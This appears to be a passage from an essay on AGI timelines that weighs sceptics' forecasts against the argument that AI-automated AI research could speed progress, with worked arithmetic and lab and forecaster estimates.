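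Sceptics have made the first kind of error too. In October 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1 per cent and did not expect agents to improve quickly at long computer tasks, but they did. Bouchard also suggested an unfamiliar video game as a test that language models were sure to fail. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. These games were much simpler than ordinary video games, but such quick progress makes a chance below 0.1 per cent very hard to defend.

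Bouchard thought that AGI would require a new kind of AI, and that this could not go from first idea to finished system in seven years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that in 2018 the same argument would have ruled out today's language models, which were then little more than a paper or two. Bouchard answered that seven years had produced impressive models but still not AGI. The history of language models shows that a new method can develop very quickly, but it doesn't show how long the next one will take to reach AGI, which language models have not reached.

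### AI that speeds up AI research

The best current argument that machines will soon match human thinking is based on the automation of AI research, not on progress in language. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, argues that AI systems will increasingly do the work of AI researchers. Better systems would speed up research, which would lead to even better systems. If this feedback is strong enough, even a large number of remaining obstacles might be overcome in only a few years.

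When AI helps with AI research, whether progress accelerates depends on how much each generation of models speeds up research and how much more research the next generation needs. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research, while the next takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each generation then takes three quarters as long to develop as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third about seven, and even an endless series would take only 1/(1 − 0.75), or four years, in total. If each generation instead makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next takes twice as much work, the first three generations take 12, 16 and about 21 months, so progress slows down even though AI helps more each time.

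*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects the evidence for acceleration. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, though the paper gives reasons to think this is too high. Anthropic also compared the model's research decisions with those of human researchers and found the model's better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it measures how much OpenAI used the models rather than how much they helped.

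The reply is that the feedback exists but is not yet strong enough to support the argument. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, well below the fourfold gain the company's researchers reported. If the pace stayed at double, twenty years of work would take ten. For it to take two or three, the speed-up would have to keep growing, and a single estimate can't show whether it will. Faster coding also leaves researchers waiting for experiments to run, just as it can leave programmers waiting for tests and approval, unless AI also helps researchers choose better experiments or manage with fewer.

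Experts disagree widely about what comes next. In August 2025 experts and superforecasters gave a chance of between 8 and 20 per cent that the growth rate of "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The forecasts are of different events, so both could be reasonable, but Clark's company would benefit if people believed him.

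His forecast can at least be tested within about two years. Even if he is right, the successor might be better mainly at tasks whose results a computer can check.
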